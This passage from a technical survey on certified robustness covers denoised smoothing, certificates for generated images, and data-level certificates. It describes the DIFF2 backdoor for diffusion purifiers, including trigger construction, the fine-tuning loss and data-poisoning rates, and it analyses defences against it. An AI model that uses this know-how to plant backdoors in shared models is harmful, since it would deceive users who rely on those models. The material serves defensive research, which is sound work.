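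### How much accuracy can users certify?

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% without training any part of the system. The best earlier method reached 57%, and denoised smoothing with a specially trained denoiser reached 33%. At a radius of 3.0, Carlini and colleagues reached only 13.1%, below the best earlier method's 23.4%. They suggest that denoisers invent content when the noise is very strong.

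Certified accuracy also depended on the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it was 63.0% at 0.5 with a large classifier pretrained on millions of other images, but 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the classifiers on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%.

A later improvement deals with errors in the denoiser's estimate. If the true noise is $\epsilon$ and the estimate is $\hat\epsilon$, the picture that reaches the classifier is

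$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

with $x$ and $\sigma$ on the denoiser's scale. The classifier therefore receives a picture unlike those in its training data, and the difference grows with the noise level. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tune the classifier on especially harmful cases. They draw random noise, move it one gradient step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier to label the resulting picture correctly. This is adversarial training with the noise as the perturbation, and it leaves the denoiser unchanged.

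The table gives certified accuracy at several radii. Each figure is the best across the noise levels tested.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noisy pictures (2019) | 49% | 37% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| Published diffusion model (2022), with a fine-tuned classifier for CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
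| Diffusion model, classifier fine-tuned on harmful noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 29% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way. The lead over the 2022 result at 0.5 could easily be chance, but the lead at 3.0 is too large to be. For comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on random noise, and it scored 68% at 0.5 and 22% at 3.0. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was smaller than Carlini and colleagues', which may explain its lower score at 0.5.

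Methods from 2026 have not clearly improved on these results. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, compared with 56% for Hedayatnia and colleagues. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods, but reports that those methods are still more accurate on ImageNet.

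One remaining weakness is that every picture gets the same noise level. Low noise gives better accuracy at small radii, but large radii require high noise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the level separately for each picture. They prove that the theorem still holds if the chosen level is the same for all pictures within the radius. To guarantee this, they also apply randomized smoothing to the program that chooses the level, and use the smaller of the two radii. This adds about 60% to the computing time. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 by 16% to 20% in relative terms over earlier ways of adapting the noise.

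In all of these methods, the certificate covers a class label. The denoised pictures are an intermediate product and differ from one noisy copy to the next. A certificate for "dog" guarantees that "dog" remains the most common answer, but the denoised pictures could change from a terrier to a poodle. Certifying a generated picture requires a different kind of proof.

### DIFF2, a backdoor in the purifier

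Denoised smoothing is attractive because a user can download the denoiser, but this also lets an attacker supply it. Li, Pang and colleagues exploit this with an attack called DIFF2 in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2025). The attacker publishes a tampered diffusion model, and a user places it in front of their own, untampered classifier. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the user will choose and cannot influence the user's random noise, but can submit pictures to be classified.

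The trigger is a faint pattern $r$ blended into the whole picture:

$$x_r=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha r$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is 0.05 by default. Li and colleagues build the attack in two stages:

1. They search for a single pattern that makes a substitute classifier mislabel as many pictures as possible. The pattern is therefore already an adversarial perturbation, and one that works on many different pictures.
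2. They fine-tune a clean denoiser on ordinary and triggered pictures together. For both kinds, the target is the noise that they actually added:

$$\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2+\lambda\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\right\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are the noisy versions of the ordinary and triggered pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the triggered ones. For triggered pictures, training uses only steps up to 300, because a purifier never adds as much noise as a generator.

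DIFF2's noise estimate is correct, unlike BadDiffusion's, but its denoiser is trained to treat the pattern as part of the picture. A clean denoiser tends to remove the pattern along with the noise, while the tampered one restores it, and the pattern then misleads the classifier.

The purification results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with no purifier, the trigger caused a standard ResNet-50 classifier to mislabel 82.1% of pictures. With a clean purifier the rate fell to 11.6%, about the same as for ordinary pictures. With the tampered purifier it was 81.7%, so the backdoor in effect switches purification off for the trigger pattern. When the attacker wanted a particular label, the attack succeeded 10.4% of the time with the clean purifier and 78.4% with the tampered one.

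The user would notice little. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.2% to 89.0%, and accuracy under a standard gradient attack fell from 86.3% to 84.5%. (The stronger attacks described earlier leave purifiers with much lower accuracy, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two models.)

DIFF2's success depends on how well the trigger transfers from the substitute classifier to the user's. The main results match those of a version that uses three substitutes. With one substitute, the attack made ResNet-50 mislabel 78.6% of pictures, but a vision transformer, a classifier with a very different structure, mislabelled only 35.4%. Adding a transformer to the substitutes raised the vision transformer's rate to 57.3%. On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures, the rates were 74.2% for ResNet-50 and 45.7% for the transformer.

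Because DIFF2 uses the ordinary loss, an attacker can also carry it out by poisoning data. Li and colleagues simulated a user who fine-tunes a clean diffusion model on CIFAR-10 data to which an attacker has added triggered pictures. At a poison rate of 0.3%, or about 150 of the 50,000 training pictures, the classifier mislabelled 41.5% of triggered pictures. This share rose to 74.9% at a poison rate of 1% and 79.1% at 2%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed near 89%. An honest developer with a trustworthy training program could therefore produce the backdoor by accident. This could not happen with BadDiffusion, because it alters the noising process.

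### What happens to the certificates?

Li and colleagues then used the tampered denoiser for denoised smoothing, with a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. They computed certified accuracy on 500 test pictures, with and without the trigger.

| Data | Radius | Ordinary pictures, clean → tampered denoiser | Triggered pictures, clean → tampered denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 61.4% → 59.8% | 59.8% → 8.7% |
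| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.3% → 44.2% | 46.7% → 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 28.8% → 25.6% | 27.4% → 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 17.3% → 15.4% | 16.6% → 4.7% |

A user who tested the tampered system on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 would see certified accuracy fall by 1.6 percentage points. On triggered pictures, it fell by 51.1 points.

With the tampered denoiser, certified accuracy on triggered pictures is higher at a radius of 1.0 than at 0.5. A single smoothed classifier cannot produce this result, because a certificate that holds up to 1.0 also holds up to 0.5. Computing a certificate does not involve applying a perturbation of that size, so the result isn't explained by Li and colleagues' suggestion that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger. The results for the two radii may come from different settings. Li and colleagues also report a significance level of 0.5, which would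 allow each certificate up to a 50% chance of being wrong. That may be a misprint, and with 10,000 copies it would change the percentages only slightly. Neither problem casts much doubt on the large gap between ordinary and triggered pictures.

The experiment does not separate the triggered pictures that got no certificate from those that got a certificate for the wrong label. The difference matters because users know to be careful when there is no certificate, but they cannot tell a certified wrong label from a certified right one.

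### Why the backdoor breaks no theorem

Each certificate applies to a particular denoiser, classifier and noise level. If the denoiser has been tampered with, the noisy copies pass through the tampered version, so the proof covers that version's behaviour, including any backdoor. Replacing or fine-tuning the denoiser would create a new function $f$, so the user would have to recompute the certificates.

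A certificate for an ordinary picture $x$ covers everything within its radius of $x$. The triggered version lies at a distance of

$$\|x_r-x\|=\alpha\,\|r-x\|$$

If that distance is below the radius, the trigger cannot change the label, no matter how the attacker trained the denoiser. The certificate does not apply to triggers beyond the radius.

Li and colleagues do not give this distance, but we can estimate it from the mixing weight. They consider a weight of about 0.06 the best balance between strength and concealment. If the pattern and a CIFAR-10 picture typically differ by 0.4 at each of the 3072 values, the distance is 0.06 × 0.4 × √3072, or about 1.3. With the default weight of 0.05, it is 1.1. A pattern made entirely of values near 0 and 1 would give a larger distance, perhaps 1.6 to 1.9.

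The trigger is probably more than twice as long as the radius of 0.5, although it changes no pixel value by more than 15 of the 255 brightness levels. With a noise level of 0.5, a trigger of length 1.3 could reduce a 99% majority to about 39% in the worst case, and only a majority above 99.5% would guarantee the label against it.

The certified accuracies also suggest a length above 0.5. With the tampered denoiser, 44.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures had the correct label and a radius of at least 1.0. A radius can shrink by no more than the length of the change, so a trigger of length 0.5 or less would leave all of these pictures with a radius of at least 0.5. Certified accuracy on triggered pictures would then be at least 44.2%, whereas Li and colleagues measured 8.7%. (This assumes that the figures for the two radii come from the same classifier, which the puzzling results above make uncertain.)

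The user may receive only the triggered picture and compute a certificate for it. If 90% of its noisy copies get the attacker's label, the user gets a valid certificate for the wrong label, with a radius of 0.64. Further changes to the picture within that radius would not correct the mistake.

A user could try to make the radius larger than the trigger. With a noise level of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues' method correctly labeled 36.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a radius of at least 1.5. If a user obtained the same figure with a tampered denoiser, no trigger shorter than 1.5 could change the labels of those pictures. This would protect against a backdoor without requiring any knowledge of the trigger, but only for about a third of the pictures, and an attacker could respond with a slightly stronger trigger.

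Larger pictures make this harder. A 256-by-256-pixel picture has 196,608 values, so the same faint pattern with a weight of 0.05 would have a length of about 9, while the largest radius in the ImageNet results above is 3.0. Certifying a radius of 9 from 10,000 copies would require a noise level of at least 2.8, nearly three times the highest level in those experiments.

### Which defences worked against DIFF2?

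Li and colleagues tested the defences on purification rather than certification. Adversarial training of the user's classifier worked best. Across four classifiers, it cut the share of triggered pictures given the attacker's chosen label to between 8.0% and 11.9%, about what chance would give with ten classes. ResNet-50 mislabelled 22.2% of triggered pictures, little more than its 19.8% error rate on ordinary pictures. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to between 72.8% and 82.5%.

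An attacker who expects this defence can partly overcome it. Li and colleagues designed a new trigger against an adversarially trained substitute and raised the mixing weight to values such as 0.2. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label in 20.2% to 37.1% of cases, and any wrong label in 49.5% to 61.7%. This trigger would be much easier to notice, because a weight of 0.2 can change a pixel value by up to 51 brightness levels. Its length would be about 4.4, by the same estimate as before.

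Re-projection limits how far the purified picture may differ from the submitted one. With a limit of 8/255 per value, it left the attack's success rate at 85.6% and reduced accuracy under ordinary adversarial attacks to 33.4%. Both results are unsurprising, because the output must stay close to a picture that already contains the trigger or perturbation.

Adversarial neuron pruning also did too much damage. By the time it had reduced the attack's success rate below 20%, accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen below 25%. The denoiser apparently uses many of the same neurons for ordinary and triggered pictures. Li and colleagues also argue, without reporting measurements, that Elijah, a defence that searches for triggers in seed noise, would fail because DIFF2's trigger is in the picture and leads to no single output.

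They had more success with a test that looks for the backdoor before anyone uses the model. The user adds noise to clean pictures up to about step 1000, denoises them fully and classifies the results. A clean model should produce a wide mixture of classes. A model with DIFF2's backdoor tends to produce some pictures that contain the trigger, so the attacker's label appears too often. The test measures the entropy of the mixture, which for ten classes reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all are equally common.

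Li and colleagues tested ten clean and ten tampered models, five times each. At first, the two groups' results overlapped when the attacker wasn't targeting a particular label. After they removed outliers and averaged neighbouring measurements, a threshold of about 2.2 separated the groups perfectly. They seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing these models' results, so it might not work as well on new ones.

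The entropy test also depends on the trigger being able to mislead a classifier by itself. Li and colleagues built another version of the attack that uses a plain 5-by-5 patch as the trigger and has the denoiser add the misleading perturbation during purification. They expect the test to miss this version. The drawback for the attacker is that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 89.2% to 80.6% and training often collapsed.

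Li and colleagues did not try adversarially fine-tuning the denoiser. The earlier objections to equivariance training as a defence against BadDiffusion apply less here, because DIFF2's trigger is a perturbation that misleads classifiers, the kind that ADBM and ADDT train a denoiser to remove. ADBM limits perturbations to 8/255 per value, not far below the 13/255 that DIFF2's default trigger can reach, and both work at the early diffusion steps. Fine-tuning a suspect denoiser this way might teach it to remove the trigger again. It would probably help less against the plain patch, because a search for small misleading changes would be unlikely to find it.

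## Can the generated image itself be certified?

No published certificate appears to limit how much a change in the seed noise can alter the image from a full diffusion sampler. The closest work on text-to-image models, *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), certifies instead that an owner's watermark survives limited changes to the weights. Researchers have proved guarantees for other kinds of generator, for labels attached to generated output and for the features inside an image encoder. Each of these could in principle be applied to a diffusion model, but the guarantees would cover much smaller changes than most triggers in seed noise.

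### Why a majority vote fails on pictures

Voting works in randomized smoothing because a classifier has few possible labels, so many noisy copies of an input get the same one. A generator given slightly different seed noise almost never returns the same picture, so in 10,000 runs each picture would get one vote.

Averaging the pictures avoids the vote, but the average of a dog facing left and a dog facing right is a blur of both. The guarantee is also weak. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) calculates a known bound for averages when the input changes by twice the noise level. For CIFAR-10-sized pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average could move by up to 37.7, while an all-black and an all-white picture are only 55.4 apart.

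### Bounding the distance between pictures

Center smoothing replaces the most common output with the most central one. It runs the generator $f$ on many noisy copies of an input $x$ and looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A ball is the set of all images within some distance of a central image, using a distance measure $d$ that the user chooses. The center of the smallest ball is the smoothed output $\bar f(x)$. A few odd outputs have little effect on this center, though they can shift an average a long way.

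Suppose the attacker can change the input by a length of at most $\epsilon_1$. Let $R$ be a radius large enough that the ball of radius $R$ around $\bar f(x)$ contains more than half of the outputs for every input $x'$ the attacker could choose. Kumar and Goldstein prove that

$$d\bigl(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\bigr)\le 2R$$

The proof is short:

1. The ball around $\bar f(x)$ contains more than half of the outputs for $x'$.
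2. The smallest ball for $x'$ contains at least half of the same outputs. The two shares add up to more than one, so some picture $y$ lies in both balls.
3. The smallest ball for $x'$ has a radius of at most $R$, because the ball in step 1 already contains enough outputs.
4. The picture $y$ is therefore within $R$ of both centres, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

The user can't test every $x'$, so they find $R$ using the bound used in ordinary randomized smoothing. If a fixed ball contains a share $p$ of the outputs for $x$, it contains at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon_1/\sigma)$ of the outputs for $x'$. To keep this lower bound above one half, the ball must contain more than $\Phi(\epsilon_1/\sigma)$ of the outputs for $x$. This threshold is 84% when the attacker's change equals the noise level $\sigma$ and 98% when it is twice as large.

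Finding the exact smallest ball is computationally hard for many distance measures. Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound from $2R$ to $3R$, but ensures that the smoothed output is an image the generator produced. With LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's features, the bound rises to $10R$ because LPIPS satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality used in step 4.

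They tested BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 random numbers into a 128-by-128-pixel picture in a single pass. They certified changes of length 0.01 to 0.05 in the vector of those numbers. If the numbers come from a standard Gaussian, the vector's typical length is about 11, so the largest certified change is less than half a percent of that. The smoothed pictures looked much like the originals, but the bound on the output grew quickly with the size of the change. The same paper gave a more useful guarantee for a face detector. For changes of length up to 0.5 in the photograph, the box around the face was sure to overlap the original box by at least 80%.

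The theorem makes no assumption about $f$, so $f$ could be a whole diffusion sampler. Certifying its output would take a lot of computation, since Kumar and Goldstein's settings for BigGAN require about 14,000 pictures per certificate. At the 825 denoised pictures per second that Carlini and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, one certificate would take 14 minutes with a 50-step sampler and almost five hours with 1000 steps.

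A larger obstacle is that noise in the seed changes what the picture shows. To rule out the attacker's target, the bound $3R$ must be smaller than the distance from the ordinary picture to the target. Even if the certificate covered only changes as large as the noise level, at least 84% of the pictures from noisy seeds would have to lie within a third of that distance from the centre. That may be possible for very small changes, but with enough noise for the certificate to cover a trigger, the sampler would produce many unrelated pictures, about as far from one another as from the target.

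### Certifying a label for the output

A vote becomes possible again if a second model sorts the outputs into a few classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that give text answers to questions about pictures. The user makes many noisy copies of the picture and asks the model the same question about each. A language model, called the oracle, marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user takes the majority verdict. The usual certified radius then applies to that verdict.

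The oracle can make mistakes. Suppose its error rate is $e$, and let $\bar q$ be the lower confidence bound on the share of answers that it marks as harmless. Seferis and colleagues prove that the true share is at least

$$\bar p=\frac{\bar q-e}{1-2e}$$

With $\bar q$ = 0.90 and $e$ = 0.05, this gives 0.944. They also prove that a user who knows only that $e$ is below one half can safely use $\bar q$ itself if $\bar q$ exceeds one half.

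Both results rest on the strong assumption that the oracle mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones as harmless, it labels 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64% of all answers as harmless. The user then gets a certificate that is valid for the oracle's verdict, even though that verdict is wrong because most of the answers are harmful.

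They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, using harmful requests that an attacker had paired with altered pictures. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. One of the four requests they plotted individually got no certificate, because the model mostly complied with it. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 gave about half the radius and took 2.8 seconds, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer. Using fewer copies would matter even more for a diffusion model, because each copy requires a full run of the sampler.

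For an image generator, $f$ would be the sampler followed by an image filter. The certificate would guarantee that most pictures made from noisy versions of the input pass the filter, which falls short of what a user needs in two ways. First, the certificate could hold while a backdoor worked perfectly, because the backdoor's target can be a harmless picture, such as the cat in BadDiffusion. Second, a user who generates one picture cares about how often the filter would reject it, and the certificate only keeps that rate below one half. With $\sigma$ = 1 and 99.9% of the pictures passing, a majority is guaranteed to pass for changes to the input of length up to 3.1, but the guaranteed pass rate stays above 99% only up to 0.76.

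Many attackers change the prompt as well as the picture. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for the prompt and the picture do not cover changes to both at once. They add Gaussian noise to the picture and random changes to the words, then derive the worst case for the two together. They apply this method to a safety filter that inspects a prompt and a picture, which may each be harmless alone but harmful in combination.

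To certify an "unsafe" verdict, they let the filter flag an input whenever the share of unsafe votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which can be well below one half. For changes to the picture alone and a share $p$ of unsafe votes, the radius is $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and 90% unsafe votes, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28, but the filter then also flags harmless inputs that get more than 10% unsafe votes.

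Nothing about a meaningless trigger, such as the string that Braun and colleagues planted, would make an input filter flag it, so certifying the filter's verdict would not help. Voting on the generated pictures might help. Suppose a user deletes each word of the prompt with a probability of 70%, generates a picture and repeats this many times. One added trigger word survives in only 30% of the prompts, so it cannot overturn a verdict that more than 72% of the pictures would have received without it. This follows from counting and holds for any backdoor that needs the word. But a prompt missing 70% of its words would rarely produce the picture the user wanted.

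### Certifying features

Many systems convert a picture into a list of numbers, its features, before doing anything else with it. In *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), Xia, Ding and colleagues certify the direction of this list. They scale each list to length 1 and average the results over noisy copies of the picture. For the original encoder $f_e$, let $\hat S$ be the average of $(1+\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the features of a noisy copy and those of the clean picture. The smoothed encoder $\hat f_e$ then satisfies

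$$\cos\bigl(\hat f_e(x'),f_e(x)\bigr)\ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

for every changed picture $x'$ within a length $\epsilon$ of $x$, provided that $\epsilon<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)$. The proof works because $(1+\cos)/2$ always lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, so a change in the input can reduce its average only as fast as it could reduce a share of votes.

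Xia and colleagues use a similarity of 0.5 as their standard, which gives a radius of $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-0.674)$. For example, an average similarity of 0.9 makes $\hat S$ equal to 0.95, and with $\sigma$ = 0.5 the radius is 0.49. Their measured averages on ImageNet pictures with the same noise were smaller for unmodified encoders. Adding a small denoiser in front of the encoder and a correction network behind it increased them several times over:

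| Encoder | Average radius, unmodified | Average radius, with denoiser and correction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Real attacks needed much larger changes than the proof covers. With the modified CLIP encoder, the stronger of two attacks left 98% of pictures above the 0.5 standard when the change had a length of 2, and 5.4% when it had a length of 8. The gap between the proof and the attacks suggests that the proof is conservative, although a better attack might narrow it.

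An image-editing model could use such an encoder for uploaded pictures. The certificate would then limit how far the features entering the denoiser can rotate, but a cosine of 0.5 still allows a rotation of 60 degrees. The theorem also does not limit how that change affects the denoiser's output. Alternatively, $f_e$ could be the whole generator followed by an encoder for the finished picture. The theorem would hold, but only for the average encoding over many noisy runs, so a minority of runs could still produce the attacker's target.

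### How much can a sampler magnify a change?

A Lipschitz constant would give a guarantee for the picture itself. If a sampler adds no fresh noise and has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, changing the seed by a length of 0.1 changes the finished picture by at most $0.1L$. This bound holds for every seed and requires no repeated sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how this approach certifies classifiers in a single pass through the network.

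A sampler applies one function after another, and the constants of such a chain multiply. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f)\le\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$$

If each step can magnify a change by a factor of 1.01, the bound on total magnification is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6 after 50 steps and 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 after 1000. On the denoiser's scale from −1 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 pictures are at most 111 apart. After 1000 steps, the bound is therefore useless for a seed change of length 0.0053, because it allows the output to change by about 111.

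The product is usually too pessimistic, as Brau and colleagues note. One reason is that a Lipschitz constant measures the size of a response but not its direction. Suppose that a denoiser's noise estimate never changes by more than its input does. The worst-case gain of a standard sampling step, with the fresh noise held fixed, is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1+\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right)$$

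and on Ho and colleagues' 1000-step schedule the product is about 13 million. The plus sign is there because the proof must allow for a denoiser that responds in the wrong direction. An equivariant denoiser responds in the right direction and removes a shift completely by the end, but the product rule cannot take credit for that.

Brau and colleagues point out that all standard neural network layers have a finite Lipschitz constant except attention layers, which text-to-image denoisers use to process the prompt. A developer would have to replace or restrict the attention layers before multiplying the layers' constants together.

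In theory, an ideal sampler can have a finite Lipschitz constant. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) considers a sampler that uses the exact score at every noise level, adds no fresh noise and takes infinitely small steps. (The score is the direction in which probability rises fastest, and is proportional to the noise estimate with its sign reversed.) Under certain conditions on the data, this sampler's map from Gaussian noise to data is Lipschitz. This is true even for data confined to a limited range, as pixel values are, where the score becomes extremely sensitive as the noise vanishes. Near the end of sampling, the strongest responses pull nearby points together, so they do not accumulate into a large magnification. The theorem gives no value for the constant, and it does not apply to a trained denoiser, whose estimates are only approximate.

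### Varied pictures require a steep map

A one-dimensional example shows how large the constant can be. Suppose the data form two equal clusters at +1 and −1, each a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ideal sampler preserves order in one dimension, because its paths cannot cross. The share of seeds below $z$ must therefore equal the share of data below the output $T(z)$, and differentiating both shares gives

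$$T'(z)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{p(T(z))}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian and $p$ is the density of the data. At the midpoint, $\varphi(0)$ is 0.399. The data density there is only 0.000535, because zero is four standard deviations from both clusters. The slope is 0.25 × $e^8$, or about 745.

The map has to be this steep because seeds just below zero must lead to one cluster and seeds just above zero to the other. Seeds of −0.1 and 0.1 give outputs of −0.65 and 0.65. At a typical seed such as 0.67, which gives an output of 1, the slope is only 0.40. Certificates computed separately for each seed could therefore be useful for most seeds, but a single constant for all seeds must be at least as large as the steepest slope.

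Lowering the constant changes what the sampler produces. Suppose a developer limits the slope to 10 and the sampler still treats both clusters alike. The seeds that give outputs between −0.25 and 0.25 must span an interval at least 0.05 wide, so about 2% of outputs fall in that gap, compared with only 0.14% of the data. In pictures, such outputs might look like a blend of two objects that never occur together.

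Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, observed the same effect in a trained model. They used data in three narrow clusters and made the learned score smoother by penalising large weights in the network. The smoother the score, the more samples appeared between the clusters. They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a distance $\delta$ from a region where data are common:

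$$p_\theta(x)\ge C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

In this formula, $C$ is the lowest density on the edge of that region, $S$ is the largest size of the score and $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. A smaller $L$ raises the bound, but the bound also depends on $S$ and may be tiny in practice. Training the denoiser to have a less smooth score reduced the number of implausible pictures, such as hands with extra fingers, by up to about 25%. Someone seeking a Lipschitz certificate would instead train for a smoother score.

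### What does a limit cost a single denoiser?

Programs that restore damaged photographs sometimes apply a denoiser many times. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is attractive there because repetition cannot then magnify an error. The same two clusters show why the limit reduces quality. Add noise of standard deviation 0.5 to a data point and call the result $y$. The estimate of the clean value with the lowest mean squared error is

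$$D(y)=0.2\,y+0.8\tanh(3.2\,y)$$

This denoiser has a slope of 2.76 at the midpoint, where a small difference in the noisy value is good evidence about which cluster the point came from. The best denoiser whose slope never exceeds 1 returns $y$ unchanged almost everywhere between −1 and 1, so it does no denoising where the choice between clusters is hardest. Its mean squared error is 0.150 instead of 0.120, an increase of about 24%, or 0.9 decibels.

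Photographs are more complicated than two clusters, so a restoration network could lose more or less than this. The loss should be largest where a small difference in the input ought to change the output, such as when the network must decide whether a faint line is an edge or noise. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 would remove the loss in the two-cluster example, but over 50 applications the bound would grow to about 10²⁴.

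### Guarantees for the collection as a whole

Some theorems cover a full sampler, but they apply to the distribution of its images rather than to each image. Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis (2024), in *Score-based generative models are provably robust*, show that a small average error in the learned score leads to a small Wasserstein-1 distance between the generated and real distributions. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *Robustness and Structure Preservation in Flow-Based Generative Models via Wasserstein Path-Space Divergences* (2024) extends such results to samplers that add no new noise during sampling.

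"Robust" here means tolerant of errors in training, such as those from limited data. A model can have this kind of guarantee, like a good FID, and still contain a dormant backdoor. Ordinary seed noise almost never contains the trigger, so the backdoor barely changes the average error.

### Certified radius and trigger size

Suppose that a user smooths the seed noise with $\sigma$ = 1 and votes on a label for each generated picture. A 99.9% majority certifies a radius of 3.09. The illustrative patch trigger has a length of 24, nearly eight times as much. A trigger of length $L$ lies within the radius only if the share of copies that disagree with the majority is below $\Phi(-L)$:

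| Trigger in the seed noise of a 32-by-32 picture | Length | Disagreement that the certificate could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and Le's faint trigger, at its limit | 3.7 | 1 copy in 9,000 |
| Li, Ma and Cheng's faint trigger, at its limit | 11 | 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Illustrative 14-by-14 patch | 24 | 1 in 7 × 10¹²⁶ |

Only the first is feasible to certify by sampling. That would take nearly 100,000 generated pictures, almost all with the same label, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 certifies a radius of only 3.2.

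More noise would increase the radius, but the user would need $\sigma$ = 7.8 to cover the patch with a 99.9% majority. They would then have to scale the sum of the seed and the added noise back down to the standard deviation that the denoiser expects. The original seed would contribute only 1.6% of the variance of that sum, so the user would in effect have replaced it. Drawing a new seed removes the trigger without needing a certificate, so smoothing the seed makes sense only for someone who must use noise supplied by another person.

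An uploaded picture is different because the user cannot replace it with a random one. As with DIFF2, the difficulty is the number of pixels. If every value in a 256-by-256-pixel picture changes by one of its 255 brightness levels, the change has a length of 1.7 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the best average radius that Xia and colleagues certified for features.

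## Can a certificate cover the training data or the weights?

For classifiers, researchers have extended certificates to the training data by adding noise to it or by dividing it among models that vote. These guarantees assume that the defender runs the training, so they cannot help a user who downloads finished weights. There is also a certificate for the weights of a text-to-image model, but it proves that a planted behaviour survives.

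### Smoothing over the training set

Randomized smoothing works for any function, so *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) treats training and classification as one function of a training set and a test picture. The defender adds Gaussian noise to every training picture, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The classifiers then vote on a noisy copy of the test picture.

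Suppose that the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to training picture $i$. The guarantee holds if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}<R$$

where $R$ is Cohen and colleagues' radius, computed from the votes of the separately trained models. The left-hand side combines the changes to all the pictures, so a trigger of length 0.1 in 100 pictures counts as 1.0. *RAB* was not quite the first attempt. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) tried the idea on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found it feasible in theory but of limited effectiveness.

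Within the radius, a test picture gets the same label as it would if the attacker had not added patterns to the training pictures. But the noise covers only pixels, so the guarantee compares against training on clean pictures that still have the attacker's wrong labels. The test picture contains the trigger in both cases, so the certificate does not cover a trigger that fools a clean classifier.

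In *Cert-SSB*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose a separate noise level for each picture, because a picture near the boundary between two classes tolerates less noise. They trained 1000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The table gives their results for a four-pixel trigger, with the best noise level at each radius.

| Data | Method | Clean pictures certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | Triggered pictures labelled correctly |
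|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RAB | 99.72% | 99.01% | 56.12% | 46.34% |
| MNIST | Cert-SSB | 99.72% | 99.20% | 81.94% | 46.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAB | 55.70% | 14.15% | 0.05% | 48.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cert-SSB | 59.50% | 20.90% | 0% | 56.55% |
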